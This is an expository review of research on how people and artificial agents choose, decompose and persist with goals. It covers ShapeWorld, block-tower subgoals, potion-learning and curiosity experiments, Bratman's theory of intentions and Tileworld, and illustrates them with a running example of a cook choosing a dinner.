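In *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis*, Byers, Zhao and Niv (2024) built a small artificial world, ShapeWorld, to compare a planner with agents that choose goals without planning. ShapeWorld contains three shapes. Each is a circle, triangle or square, has low, medium or high shading, and is plain or striped. Each shape therefore has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 variants, and the three together have 18³ = 5,832 possible states.

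On each move, the agent picks one shape to act on another. The second shape switches between plain and striped, its shading moves closer to that of the first, and with probability 0.8 it takes on the first shape's number of sides. Any of the 5,832 states can be the goal. The starting state is random, and the agent has to choose its goal before learning it, because otherwise it could pick a state one move away.

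Reaching any goal brings the same reward, so the goals differ only in how easy they are to reach:

R(s) = 1 if s = s_g, and −1 otherwise.

Here s is the current state and s_g is the goal. Each step that does not reach the goal adds a penalty of 1, which represents the effort of acting and deciding.

The first agent is an optimal planner. It uses a method called value iteration, which begins with a guess about the value of every state and corrects each guess from the values of the states that could come next, until the numbers settle. For one goal, this gives V*(s | s_g), the value of state s if the agent acts as well as possible. The planner then averages over the states where it might start:

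V_g(s_g) = Σ V*(s | s_g) p(s).

The symbol Σ means adding up over all states, and p(s) is the probability of starting in state s, here 1/5,832.

The rules of ShapeWorld make some of these averages much better than others. A shape can copy another's number of sides, but no move creates a number of sides that no shape has. The agent can therefore make three circles only if it starts with at least one, as it does in 19 of the 27 possible combinations of sides. To end with a circle, a triangle and a square in particular places, it must start with all three in place, which happens in 1 combination out of 27, because any successful copying would eliminate one of them.

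If we ignore shading and stripes and discount each later step by a factor of 0.9, a start from which the agent can't reach the goal has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −10. If all the other starts are three steps from the goal, each has a value of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 = −1.09. The average value is then about −3.7 for the three circles and about −9.7 for the three different shapes.

The planner can simply take the goal with the highest average, or choose at random in a way that favours good goals:

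P(s_g) = e^V_g(s_g) / Σ e^V_g(s′),

where P(s_g) is the probability of choosing s_g, e is about 2.718, and s′ stands for each possible goal in turn. With the averages above, the planner would be about 380 times as likely to choose the three circles as the three different shapes.

To make this one choice, the planner solves 5,832 planning problems and calculates about 34 million values, one for each pair of start and goal. With a fourth shape, it would solve 104,976 problems and calculate 11 billion values. The numbers are this high partly because the agent doesn't know where it will start and its moves can fail. If it knew its starting state and every move worked, a single search outwards from that state would find the shortest route to every goal. The cook's situation is closer to this, because the cook knows what is in the kitchen. But even a single search has to visit every reachable state,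 and a kitchen has far more than 5,832 states.

### Choosing a goal by its description

The second agent in ShapeWorld chooses a short description and then a state that fits it. The descriptions are small programs, like those that Davidson and colleagues used for games. They come from a grammar G, a set of rules for building descriptions, with a probability for each. The agent draws a description z from G, such as "three circles" or "three the same", and picks one of the matching states at random. Its probability of choosing state s is

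P_G(s) = Σ P_G(z) P(s | z).

Here P_G(z) is the probability of drawing the description z, P(s | z) is the probability of then picking s, and the sum runs over all descriptions.

Suppose the agent draws "three the same" one time in ten, and that this means three identical shapes. Only 18 of the 5,832 states fit, so each gets a probability of 0.1/18, about 32 times what it would get if all states were equally likely. The description "three different" is equally short, but if it means that no two shapes are identical, 4,896 states fit it, so each gets very little probability.

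The third agent picks any state at random. Like the program-based agent, it solves one planning problem, only after choosing its goal, to work out how to reach it. The planner has already worked out how to reach every goal before it chooses, so it has no planning left to do.

Byers and colleagues compared how likely each agent was to choose each state. The planner and the program-based agent largely agreed on the best goals, such as three identical shapes. Among the other goals, the planner still distinguished easier ones from harder ones, while the program-based agent treated nearly all of them alike. In a workshop abstract, Byers and colleagues describe the method as efficiently approximating an optimal agent. In the paper, they are more cautious and call it a coincidence that some symmetric states are also the easiest to reach.

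Byers and colleagues wrote the grammar by hand to favour symmetric states, in a world whose rules make shapes more alike, so it is not much of a coincidence that the agent chooses goals it can reach. If each move made the second shape less like the first, the agent would still choose identical shapes, even though they had become hard to reach. Byers and colleagues acknowledge that the grammar would probably fail under different rules. They had therefore built much of the judgement of feasibility into the grammar before the agent made any choice. A person would have to get that judgement from evolution or experience.

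The cook might use a similar rule, such as "choose dishes with few ingredients". It works well for omelettes and tomato salad. But a cook following it might also choose hand-pulled noodles, which are hard to make even though they need little more than flour, water and salt.

The simulation also leaves out most of what makes the cook's choice hard. The researchers assigned every goal the same reward, so the agent never has to weigh a better goal against an easier one. The program-based agent must also reach one exact state, whereas any of 216 states would satisfy someone who just wanted three circles. Most human goals are similarly broad, since many different plates of noodles would count as a good dinner. Byers and colleagues collected no human data, so their simulation shows that an agent could choose feasible goals without planning for each one, but not that people do.

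### Judging difficulty at a glance

People can judge an unfamiliar task well without much planning. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented 121 variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. They asked 238 people to read the rules and estimate, without playing, the chances of a first-player win and of a draw.

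A simple model predicted these estimates almost as well as any model could, given how much people differed. It simulates playing each game about six times, with two players who look only one move ahead and try both to make progress and to block each other. It explained 81 per cent of the variation in people's average estimates across games. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained 65 per cent, although it examined about 500 times as many positions, and one whose players moved at random explained 47 per cent. People's estimates were also reasonably accurate. In the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could calculate the result of perfect play, that result accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

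A few rough simulations may therefore be enough to judge whether a new goal can be reached. The cook could imagine pulling the dough a few times and notice how often it breaks. But most players already know games like noughts and crosses, so they know roughly what a sensible move looks like, while a cook who has never handled stretchy dough has less experience to base a simulation on.

Faster judgments can go wrong in predictable ways. In the experiments of *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023), people glanced at puzzles and said whether each had a solution. Half the puzzles were solvable, but the researchers told some people that a third were and others that two-thirds were. People who were told the higher figure called more puzzles solvable. People were also more likely to call a puzzle solvable if it contained easily named shapes or common words, although the researchers had made sure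 that these features were unrelated to whether it could be solved.

These first impressions can affect what people do next. In an earlier study by Lauterman and Ackerman, people spent longer on shape puzzles they had first judged solvable, whether or not the puzzles could be solved. In the 2023 experiments, first impressions predicted later attempts for shape puzzles but not for word puzzles. If people judge goals in the same way, they may overrate goals made of familiar parts and give up too early on strange but feasible ones.

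### Breaking a goal into parts

Planning takes much less computation if the cook can divide the plan into parts. Making noodles involved ten decisions with four options each, or 1,048,576 possible sequences. If the cook treats a ready dough as a subgoal, and can plan the five decisions before it and the five after it separately, the cook has only 4⁵ + 4⁵ = 2,048 sequences to compare. This reduction depends on finding a good place to divide the plan, which also takes thought.

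Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone walking from work to the post office. This person has never planned that route but knows the way to a café, and the route from there is easy to work out. Going via the café may take longer to walk but less time to plan. In their model, the value of heading from state s to subgoal z is

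R(s, z) = Σ P(π, t | s, z) [R(π) − t].

Here π is a plan, t is the time taken to find it, and P(π, t | s, z) is the probability that the person's way of searching produces that plan in that time. R(π) is the plan's reward, which is the negative of its number of steps. For example, a direct route of 6 steps that takes 10 units of time to find is worth −16. A route of 8 steps via the café that takes 4 units to find is worth −12, so the detour is better.

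The model adds these values along a chain of subgoals and looks for the chain with the highest total. It then averages that total over all the journeys a person might have to make, and the best set of subgoals has the highest average. The café is a useful subgoal if it simplifies many trips.

Correa and colleagues compared several theories on all 11,117 possible networks of eight connected places, and tested 806 people on 30 of them. Each person made repeated journeys through one network, then named the places they would use as subgoals. Among theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, a version of the model that measures planning time by a step-by-step search best predicted people's choices. A simpler measure, which ranks places by how often they lie on the shortest routes between other places, predicted the choices even better, and its predictions are close to the model's.

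That measure would also take a lot of work to calculate, because it requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places. Correa and colleagues doubt that people calculate it. Their results suggest that people choose subgoals that make planning easier, but do not show how people recognise those subgoals.

### Progress against the effort of planning

An experiment with block towers comes closer to measuring the effort itself. Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025), in *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, asked people to copy virtual towers from a stock of rectangular blocks. A subgoal was a rectangular part of the tower. Nobody could move a block after placing it, so a careless start could make the rest impossible. In the model, the usefulness of subgoal g is

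U_g = P_g − λC_g,

where P_g is the share of the tower that it completes, C_g is the effort of planning it, and λ sets how much that effort counts. If λ is 0.01, completing 40 per cent of the tower with 20 units of planning is worth 0.2, while completing 30 per cent with 5 units is worth 0.25.

Binder and colleagues measured C_g by the number of states that a search program examined before it found a solution. They compared this measure with the planning times of 80 people, who could think as long as they liked but then had to build quickly. In matched pairs of subgoals, people took longer 66 per cent of the time to plan the one for which the program had examined more states.

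They then simulated builders with different strategies on 500 towers:

| How the simulated builder chose subgoals | Subgoals evaluated, on average | States searched to plan the chosen ones | Towers that became impossible to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered only the next subgoal | 111 | 13.6 | 68% |
| Considered the next two | 1,141 | 9.0 | 17% |

Without subgoals, the program searched about 1,340 states per tower. Subgoals eliminated nearly all of this search, but choosing them in the simulation required knowing how hard each candidate was to plan. A person who found this out by planning for every candidate could lose much or all of the saving, so subgoals help only people who can judge difficulty with little effort.

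People can apparently judge which of two goals is easier without fully planning either. In another experiment, 79 people saw two parts of a tower that were the same size but differed in difficulty, and picked the easier one 73 per cent of the time. They took 6.7 seconds on average, whereas other people had needed about 10 seconds to plan one such part. Those who thought for longer chose better, which suggests that they were simulating part of the solution. But they were told to pick whichever part seemed easier to complete quickly, so the experiment measured how well people can judge difficulty, not how much they care about it.

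To test what people care about, Binder and colleagues had two more groups of 100 people choose where to start each tower and then finish it. The two starting points were about equally large and hard, but one made the rest of the tower harder to plan. Strategies that looked beyond the next subgoal predicted people's choices better than one that didn't. Versions that weighed both progress and planning effort predicted choices better than versions that counted only one. Even the best strategies left much about people's choices unexplained, and about a quarter of people said they rarely or never considered what would come later.

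### When two goals compete

A person with two possible goals may not have to decide right away which is feasible. In *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit*, Ott, Marković and colleagues (2020) had 89 people play a game with two scores, A and B, and 15 turns. Reaching 10 points on one score earned 5 cents, and reaching 10 on both earned 10 cents. On each turn, the player could accept or refuse a random offer. Some offers added a point to one score, and others moved a point from one score to the other. Players could use the second kind to keep the scores level and try for both goals, or to secure one goal first.

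Ott and colleagues compared the players with a program that planned through to the last turn. On the first turn, people's choices between these strategies differed from the program's 42 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. By the last turn, they differed only 4 per cent of the time. Yet over the whole experiment people earned 388.5 cents on average, compared with the program's 405.

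People often misjudged which goals were feasible. In the hardest games, where the program never reached both goals, 40 per cent of people's choices aimed at both when the program would have secured one. In the easiest games, 29 per cent of their choices were too cautious, and they reached both goals 71 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for the program.

In the researchers' model, the probability that a player aims for both goals is

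p = 1 / (1 + e^−(βD + θ)).

D is how many more cents the player can expect from aiming for both goals than from securing one, according to a full plan. The number β measures how strongly the plan affects the choice, and θ is a fixed preference for aiming for both. Typical values were 1.82 for β and 0.55 for θ. Early in a game, D was usually small, about 0.12 in either direction. At −0.12, where securing one goal was slightly better, a typical player would still aim for both 58 per cent of the time. Late in a game, the average size of D was 0.89, and at −0.89 the same player would aim for both only 26 per cent of the time.

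Ott and colleagues conclude that people rely on a simple preference while the goals are far away and plan as the end approaches. The model doesn't show that people plan less at the start, though doing so would make sense, because planning takes the most effort then and affects the result least. The model assumes a full plan on every turn, as Ott and colleagues point out, and the preference matters more early on only because D is smaller then. A version in which β and θ could change during the game fitted the data less well. Someone who planned throughout, but always slightly preferred pursuing both goals, would make the same choices. Measuring thinking times, or using a version of the game in which the early turns matter most, could help to separate these explanations.

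Starting on a goal can show, with little effort, whether it is feasible. *SUN* (2026) describes an artificial agent that gives up a goal when its estimated value falls below what it was when the agent chose it, since this may mean that the goal is out of reach. The cook could likewise mix a little dough, try to stretch it, and make risotto if it breaks. This works when the early steps take little time or effort and leave the familiar goal available. It would have worked badly with the block towers, where people could not undo a mistake.

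### From subgoals to final goals

The studies by Correa, Binder and their colleagues give better evidence about how people judge difficulty than about how they choose final goals. In both, the researchers supplied the final goal, so a subgoal could be judged by how far it helped the person towards that goal. The cook has no such measure for comparing noodles with risotto, unless both serve a further goal, such as pleasing the guests.

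Choosing an easy subgoal also need not mean settling for less. Someone who walks via the café still posts the letter, and someone who begins with the easier half of a tower can still build all of it. But a cook who chooses risotto because it is easier to plan gives up the noodles. People might gladly save effort on the way to a goal and still refuse to choose the goal itself because it is easier. The value of λ that describes how they pick the next part of a tower may therefore poorly predict how they would choose between towers.

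Ott and colleagues' game is closer to a choice of final goals, since players could give up one goal to secure the other. But the game specified both goals and their rewards, and players already knew how to pursue them.

A more direct test would let people choose which of two whole towers to build. Both would have the same number of blocks, but the one that is harder to plan would pay more. The experimenter would have to tell people truthfully how often others like them succeed with each tower, because they might otherwise avoid the harder one only for fear of failing. If they still chose the easier tower when the extra money was worth more than the extra time, the effort of planning would be affecting their choice of final goal. As with the cook's recipe, giving them a finished plan for the harder tower would help to rule out that they simply dislike it.

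## What people do when they choose goals freely

People copying block towers could choose where to start but not what to build. In a few other experiments, researchers had people choose repeatedly from several goals and recorded their choices. If the effort of finding better goals keeps people with familiar ones, people in these experiments should mostly stay with a goal once they have mastered it.

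### Six potions and no reward

Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, had 175 students play alchemists in an online game. On each of 144 turns, a student chose one of six potions and tried to make it from four ingredients. Four potions needed two ingredients, and the other two needed all four. Students could use each ingredient only once per attempt and the order mattered, so a two-ingredient potion had 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient potion had 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Only one recipe worked for each potion. If the student found it, a flask filled up. Otherwise, it stayed empty.

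The students received course credit no matter how they played. Success earned no points or money, and nobody told them to learn the recipes. Afterwards they took a surprise test in which they had to make each potion four times without being told whether they had succeeded. Without this test, a student who made the same potion on every turn would have looked like a perfect learner.

A solved potion is a familiar goal, because the student knows how to make it and can tell when it has worked. With an unsolved potion, the student lacks only the recipe. The students never had to think of a goal, because the game gave them a menu of six potions and showed how many ingredients each needed. The experiment therefore tests only one part of the effort of discovering a goal, which is finding out how to reach it. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that people often invent their own goals outside the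 laboratory.

### How the students chose

Many students kept working on one potion until they solved it, then moved on to another. They often tried recipes in a fixed order, such as the first ingredient with the second and then the first with the third, so they had to remember only the last one. Some students who had solved every potion went through them all again, apparently for practice. One reported starting with the easiest recipes and later choosing potions at random as a memory test.

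In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to language models and re-analysed the students' choices. Students chose the same potion twice in a row 54 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent expected from random choices. They succeeded on 40 per cent of turns during the game and 64 per cent in the test, probably because many of their failures in the game came from searching for recipes they later knew.

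Each four-ingredient potion received 19 per cent of the choices, and each two-ingredient potion received 15 per cent. Students may have chosen the harder potions more often because they take longer to solve, rather than because they liked a challenge. Suppose a student solved all six potions without repeating a failed recipe, then practised them equally for the remaining turns. The search would take an average of 6.5 attempts for each easy potion, which has 12 possible recipes, and 12.5 for each hard one, which has 24. That is 51 attempts in total, leaving 93 turns for practice. The student would choose each hard potion on 19 per cent of turns and each easy one on 15 per cent, without any preference for difficulty. Real students took more attempts and did not all solve every potion, so the exact match is partly luck.

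A comparison of the two four-ingredient potions supports this explanation. The recipe for one of them joined the recipes for two easier potions. Students succeeded with it more often than with the other (37 per cent of attempts versus 29 per cent) but chose it less often (18 per cent of turns versus 21 per cent).

Molinaro and colleagues used a computer program to sort the students into four groups by how they played:

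| How the group played | Students | Success in the game | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned efficiently, using links between recipes | 75 | 59% | 86% |
| Struggled with four-ingredient potions but often chose them | 53 | 26% | 62% |
| Switched often and frequently failed to learn recipes | 39 | 18% | 27% |
| Kept to a few potions they had mastered | 8 | 67% | 46% |

Only the eight students in the last group clearly preferred familiar goals. They succeeded most often during the game but did much worse when the test required other potions. One student who played this way explained, "I used the one that let me win each time." Eight people are too few to show much about such players. But if the effort of discovery were a strong deterrent in this game, we would expect more students to have played this way.

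That effort was probably small. Each attempt was quick, and students had to play all 144 turns whichever potions they chose, so making a familiar potion saved them the mental effort of searching but little time. The cook, by contrast, gives up part of a free evening to look for a new dish. We therefore can't learn much from the results about what people do when discovery takes a lot of time.

### Learning progress and latent learning progress

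One explanation for the students' choices is that people like to feel they are improving. Learning progress is the rate at which performance on a goal improves. For example, if a student makes a potion correctly in 3 of 10 attempts and then in 7 of the next 10, the success rate has risen by 0.4.

This measure misses some kinds of progress. Molinaro and colleagues give the example of someone trying to open a combination lock. Every attempt fails until the last one, so performance doesn't improve, but each failure rules out a combination. They call this hidden kind of progress latent learning progress. For a potion that a student has not yet solved, they measure it as

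L = 1 − (recipes tried ÷ possible recipes),

counting each recipe only once. When the student solves the potion, L drops to 0. Despite the name, a high value means that the student is still far from the solution. A student who has tried 9 of 12 recipes has an L of 0.25, while one who has tried 6 of 24 has an L of 0.75.

In their model, each potion g has a score based on the student's recent success with it, V, and on L:

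S(g) = aV(g) + bL(g).

The weights a and b describe how much each quantity affects the student's choices. (The full model uses a running estimate of L, which approaches the formula's value over several turns.) As with the planner in ShapeWorld, the probability of choosing a potion is proportional to e^S(g).

Suppose b is −3 and the two unsolved potions above are otherwise equal. The potion with 9 of 12 recipes tried scores −0.75, and the one with 6 of 24 tried scores −2.25. The student is then about 4.5 (e^1.5) times as likely to choose the first as the second.

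### Which measure fits better

Molinaro and colleagues compared five versions of the model, all of which included recent success. They estimated how well each version accounted for the students, which is roughly the share of students it described best:

| What the model added to recent success | Share |
|---|---|
| Latent learning progress | 63% |
| Latent learning progress and links between recipes | 22% |
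| Learning progress | 12% |
| Links between recipes | 4% |
| Nothing | 0% |

The result was similar in analyses that allowed for a tendency to repeat earlier choices, and in analyses that counted a potion as solved only after three successes. This is good evidence that students took account of how much of the search remained. But the game was designed to separate ordinary learning progress from latent progress, and it suits the latent measure. Ordinary learning progress stays at 0 until the first success, so it can't distinguish a potion that a student has nearly solved from one the student has barely tried. Latent progress would be harder to define in the many activities where a failure doesn't rule out one option from a short list.

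The formula also assumes that students remember every recipe they have tried, but some probably didn't. Two of the potions were made from other potions, with 12 possible recipes each, and students who learned both took about 12 attempts for one and 13 for the other. Someone who never repeated a failed recipe would need an average of 6.5 attempts for each potion.

Latent learning progress also can't explain why students left a potion they had solved. L is then 0, which is the most attractive value if b is negative. In the model, students leave because a is negative too, so they tend to avoid potions they have recently made successfully. The average weights were about −4 for success (a) and −2.8 for latent progress (b). With weights of −4 and −3, a mastered potion scores −4. The student would be about 26 times as likely to choose an unsolved potion with 9 of 12 recipes tried as the mastered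 one, and about 6 times as likely to choose one with 6 of 24 tried. The model describes the move away from familiar potions accurately, but doesn't explain why success made them less attractive.

### Learning about monsters

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested ordinary learning progress in a guessing game with 382 people. Players chose one of four families of monsters, guessed which of two foods a monster from that family liked, and saw whether they were right. In the easiest family, a single feature determined the food, so monsters with a big flame might like fries and those with a small flame salad. The second family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the food was random, so nobody could learn to predict it.

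After some practice with every family, players made 250 guesses, choosing a family each time. Everyone was paid $1 regardless of performance. The researchers told about half of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and to expect a test. The others were free to choose as they liked:

| Family | Choices of players with no set aim | Choices of players expecting a test |
|---|---|---|
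| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature and a distraction | 21% | 19% |
| Two features combined | 22% | 23% |
| Random | 23% | 37% |

Players with no set goal chose the easiest family most often, as we would expect if they were saving effort. They were online workers earning a dollar for a task lasting up to an hour, so they may have had more reason to save effort than the students making potions. Even so, 52 of these 186 players mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 of the 196 who expected a test.

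Ten and colleagues modelled each family's appeal as a weighted sum of the player's recent accuracy and learning progress. Recent accuracy was the share of correct answers in the player's last 15 guesses about that family. Learning progress was the difference between the share correct in the first 10 of those guesses and in the last 9, which overlap. The model with both quantities fitted best for 71 per cent of players who expected a test and 74 per cent of the others.

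Choosing tasks by learning progress can help people avoid impossible ones. A player who looks only for families with many wrong answers will be drawn to the random one, because its error rate never falls. Of the players whose choices depended mainly on learning progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who preferred families with many wrong answers.

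But the model does not show that people in general were attracted to progress. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was only 0.08 for players with no set aim and 0.06 for those expecting a test. The weights varied widely, so many players must have tended to avoid families on which their performance was changing. The formula also counts a fall in performance as progress, because people may want to return to something they are forgetting. As a result, someone guessing at random would have an average learning progress of about 0.14 by chance.

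Researchers disagree about whether falls in performance should count as learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that they should, and call for new experiments to distinguish between interpretations of learning progress.

### The pull of novelty

People may also leave a goal because another one is new to them. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 people guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear after hiding behind a hedge. Each character had its own hiding pattern. Players earned nothing for correct guesses and could switch between characters whenever they liked.

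Poli and colleagues used a learning model to estimate how much each player's predictions were improving. Players were more likely to stay with a character while their predictions were improving. An increase in improvement of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) made them about 12 per cent less likely to leave. The novelty of the current character had no clear effect on whether they left.

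Novelty mattered more when players chose where to go next. If one of the other two characters was one standard deviation more novel, the odds of choosing it were 2.4 times as high. The same difference in expected progress made the odds 1.3 times as high. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. People may therefore leave a goal because they have stopped improving, but choose the next one largely because they have spent little time on it.

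The researchers excluded four people who never tried a second character. That makes sense in a study of exploration, but these four would provide evidence of attachment to a familiar goal, so excluding them makes people look slightly more adventurous than they are.

Earlier evidence gave less support to the idea that learning progress guides people's choices. Poli and colleagues describe a study by Baranes and others in which adults chose among 64 games. The players' reports of their progress did not predict what they chose next. They tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they had not played. People may be poor at reporting their progress, or may respond to it without being aware of it. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) did not rely on such reports. They used a similar hiding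 game with 102 four-year-olds, who also tended to choose characters that were more novel and offered more progress.

### A reward for progress or a cheap search

In all these experiments, many people stopped pursuing goals they could already reach, although no one paid them to switch. A simple explanation is that progress is an intrinsic reward, perhaps an inherited one like those that Singh and colleagues studied in simulated agents. A nearly solved potion would then be attractive because the student can tell they are getting closer to the solution.

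But a student who doesn't enjoy making progress might make the same choice, because the nearly solved potion takes less effort to finish. If three recipes remain, finding the right one takes two attempts on average, and the next attempt has a one-in-three chance of working. If 18 remain, it takes 9.5 attempts on average, and the next has a one-in-18 chance. Similarly, if the cook had half worked out both noodles and dumplings, it would make sense to finish whichever needed less work, even if the cook found the work tedious.

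Limits on time and effort can explain which unsolved potion a student chose, but not why students looked for a second recipe at all. If all the potions are equally good, then under Weitzman's search rule, a student who has solved one should keep making it, because another would be no better. Students must have gained something else from the search. They may have expected to need the recipes later, since students are used to tests, or they may have been bored with making the same potion or enjoyed solving the puzzle.

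Some independent evidence suggests that people value signs of progress. In *Making Progress on the Effort Paradox*, Devine and Otto (2021) had people choose between easier and harder versions of a mental task, some of which came with a bar that filled up as they worked. People strongly preferred the easier version when only it had the bar, but no longer clearly preferred it when only the harder version had the bar. They seemed willing to work harder to see their progress. However, the bar showed how much of the task they had completed, not how much they had learned, so they may just have wanted to know how much was left.

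### How to tell the two apart

Making the search harder would not be enough to separate these explanations, because someone who enjoys progress may still give up when it takes too much effort. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, found that people can stay curious about an answer while becoming less willing to work for it. In one experiment, people had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. They rated their curiosity almost the same on average, at 3.53 and 3.56 on a seven-point scale. In another, where people could skip the rest of the key presses, they continued for 49 per cent of the answers that required little effort and 41 per cent of those that required more.

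A better test would give students a reason to stay with a familiar potion and remove any practical reason to leave it. Suppose every successful potion paid 5 cents, and the researchers truthfully told students that there would be no test and the recipes would have no later use. A student who had solved one potion could then earn 5 cents every turn by making it again. Solving another potion with three recipes left to try would take one failed attempt on average, which would cost the student 5 cents in lost earnings. With 18 recipes left, it would cost about 43 cents. The earnings students gave up would show how much they wanted something other than the money.

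The researchers could find out what the students wanted by offering them the missing recipes. Students who were bored with the old potion should accept, because the recipe makes it easy to switch. Those who wanted to solve the puzzle should refuse, or lose interest in the potion after seeing the answer. In another version, the researchers could announce a paid test of all the recipes. Students who were searching only to prepare for the test should accept the recipes, while those who enjoyed making progress would still have a reason to refuse some.

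The researchers could also offer two unsolved potions with three recipes left to try, one with 12 possible recipes and the other with 24. Both would take two more attempts on average, so a student who only wanted to save effort should have no preference. But L would be 0.25 for the first potion and 0.125 for the second. With a weight of −3, the model predicts that students would choose the second potion about 1.5 times as often, because they have completed a larger share of the search.

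## Why agents stay with a goal once chosen

Students in the potion game usually left a potion once they had mastered it, but many kept working on an unsolved one until they found the recipe. Finishing what one has started is often sensible. Goal persistence is the tendency to keep a chosen goal even when a better one is available. For example, suppose the cook decides on Saturday morning to make hand-pulled noodles for dinner. At five o'clock a neighbour offers a fresh crab, which would make a better dinner with less work, but the cook carries on with the noodles.

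### Five causes that look alike

The cook may have stopped comparing dinners after the morning's decision, to save time and thought. Or the cook may have compared them but found it an effort to switch from thinking about dough to thinking about crab. The cook may not want to waste the $20 already spent on special flour, which economists call a sunk cost because no later choice can recover it. If the cook has made noodles on the last ten Saturdays, choosing them again may just be a habit. Deciding on noodles may also have made the cook want them more.

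These causes can act together, but each makes a prediction that the others do not:

| Cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Saved deliberation | The cook switches if a trusted friend does the comparing and reports that crab would be better |
| Cost of switching mental representations | The cook switches more readily to dumplings, which use the same dough, than to a crab dinner that is just as good and as easy |
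| Sunk-cost reasoning | The cook is more likely to stay after paying $20 for the flour than after getting the same flour free |
| Repetition habit | The more often the cook has chosen noodles, the more likely they are to stay, even if those dinners were no better than others |
| Value conferred by adopting the goal | The cook will work harder for noodles just after choosing them than just before, even with nothing spent and no other dinner on offer |

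### Bratman's argument for settled intentions

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that settling on a goal saves deliberation. People have little time to think, often least when they have to act. A cook who decides at breakfast to make noodles can spend the day on narrower questions, such as where to buy flour. The cook can also ignore options that conflict with the plan, such as a six o'clock film that would overlap with pulling the noodles.

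A cook who has decided what to make saves further deliberation only by not reconsidering when something new turns up. Bratman concludes that agents with limited time and computation do better if their intentions resist reconsideration, though not absolutely. For Holton and colleagues, this stability means that it takes more evidence to reopen an intention than it took to form it.

Bratman judges the general habit of reconsidering decisions or not, as well as the single case. This is his reply to the objection that the argument may seem to make a bad decision good merely because someone has made it. A cook who usually sticks to the morning's choice of dinner may eat better over a year than one who reconsiders it every hour, even if reconsidering would have improved a few dinners.

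This justifies a cook who never considers the crab, but not one who considers it, finds it better and makes noodles anyway. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the crab would improve dinner by 4 points. Comparing the two dinners takes 1 point's worth of effort, and changing plans would take another. The expected gain from comparing is ¼ × (4 − 1) = 0.75 points, which is less than the 1 point of effort it takes, so by the search rule the cook should not compare them. But if the neighbour truthfully says that the crab would be 4 points better, no comparison is needed. Changing plans then gains 4 − 1 = 3 points, so the cook should take the crab.

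### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid in which a robot scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes, tiles and obstacles appear and disappear while the robot is thinking. The robot's design followed Bratman's argument. A filter discarded options that conflicted with the robot's current plan, unless one looked promising enough to consider further. Pollack and Ringuette ran initial experiments to study how the best way of reasoning depends on the environment.

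In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare degrees of commitment. Their "bold" agents finished a plan before reconsidering it, while "cautious" agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time checking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents could do better by dropping hopeless plans and taking new opportunities. The advantage of being bold grew as planning took longer.

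A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the nearest hole is always ten steps away and each step takes one unit of time. In each unit, the hole has a fixed chance of vanishing. An agent sets off for a new hole as soon as it has filled the last one or discovered that it is gone. The table shows how many holes it fills in 100 units of time, on average:

| When the agent reconsiders | 1% chance of vanishing | 10% chance of vanishing |
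|---|---|---|
| Only on arrival | 9.0 | 3.5 |
| After every step, taking 0.1 units | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| After every step, taking 1 unit | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Only when the hole vanishes, noticing at once and without effort | 9.5 | 5.4 |

The last agent does best in both worlds. Kinny and Georgeff likewise found that bold agents did better if they also reconsidered when they noticed certain changes, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. An agent can therefore commit to a goal and still give it up if it fails, as long as the failure is easy to notice.

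Tileworld shows that committing to a goal can be efficient, but it does not show that people persist for this reason. People may also persist out of habit or regret about wasted effort, which Tileworld's agents did not have.

### Losing sight of the alternatives

People also seem to watch their current goal more closely than the alternatives. In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) had 30 people play a game in which they filled fishing nets with octopus, crab or fish. On each turn, players saw how much of each was available and chose one to add. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant emptying it. Players earned a reward only for a full net. The amounts drifted from turn to turn, with a 10 per cent chance of a large jump.

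Players stayed with their current catch longer than a program that simulated possible futures and chose the kind of catch that would fill the net soonest. The difference was especially large when the net was nearly full. As the net filled, players responded less to better alternatives and, to a lesser extent, to a collapse in their current catch.

In a separate task, players briefly saw symbols for the three kinds of seafood and had to remember where each had appeared. They remembered the positions of the kind they were collecting more accurately, although their answers had no effect on the fishing. Players with a larger difference in accuracy also persisted more (a correlation of 0.50).

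These results are consistent with people staying with a goal to save deliberation, since someone who hardly notices the alternatives spends little time comparing them. But emptying a net wastes the work of filling it, so sunk-cost reasoning could also explain why players became more reluctant to switch as the net filled.

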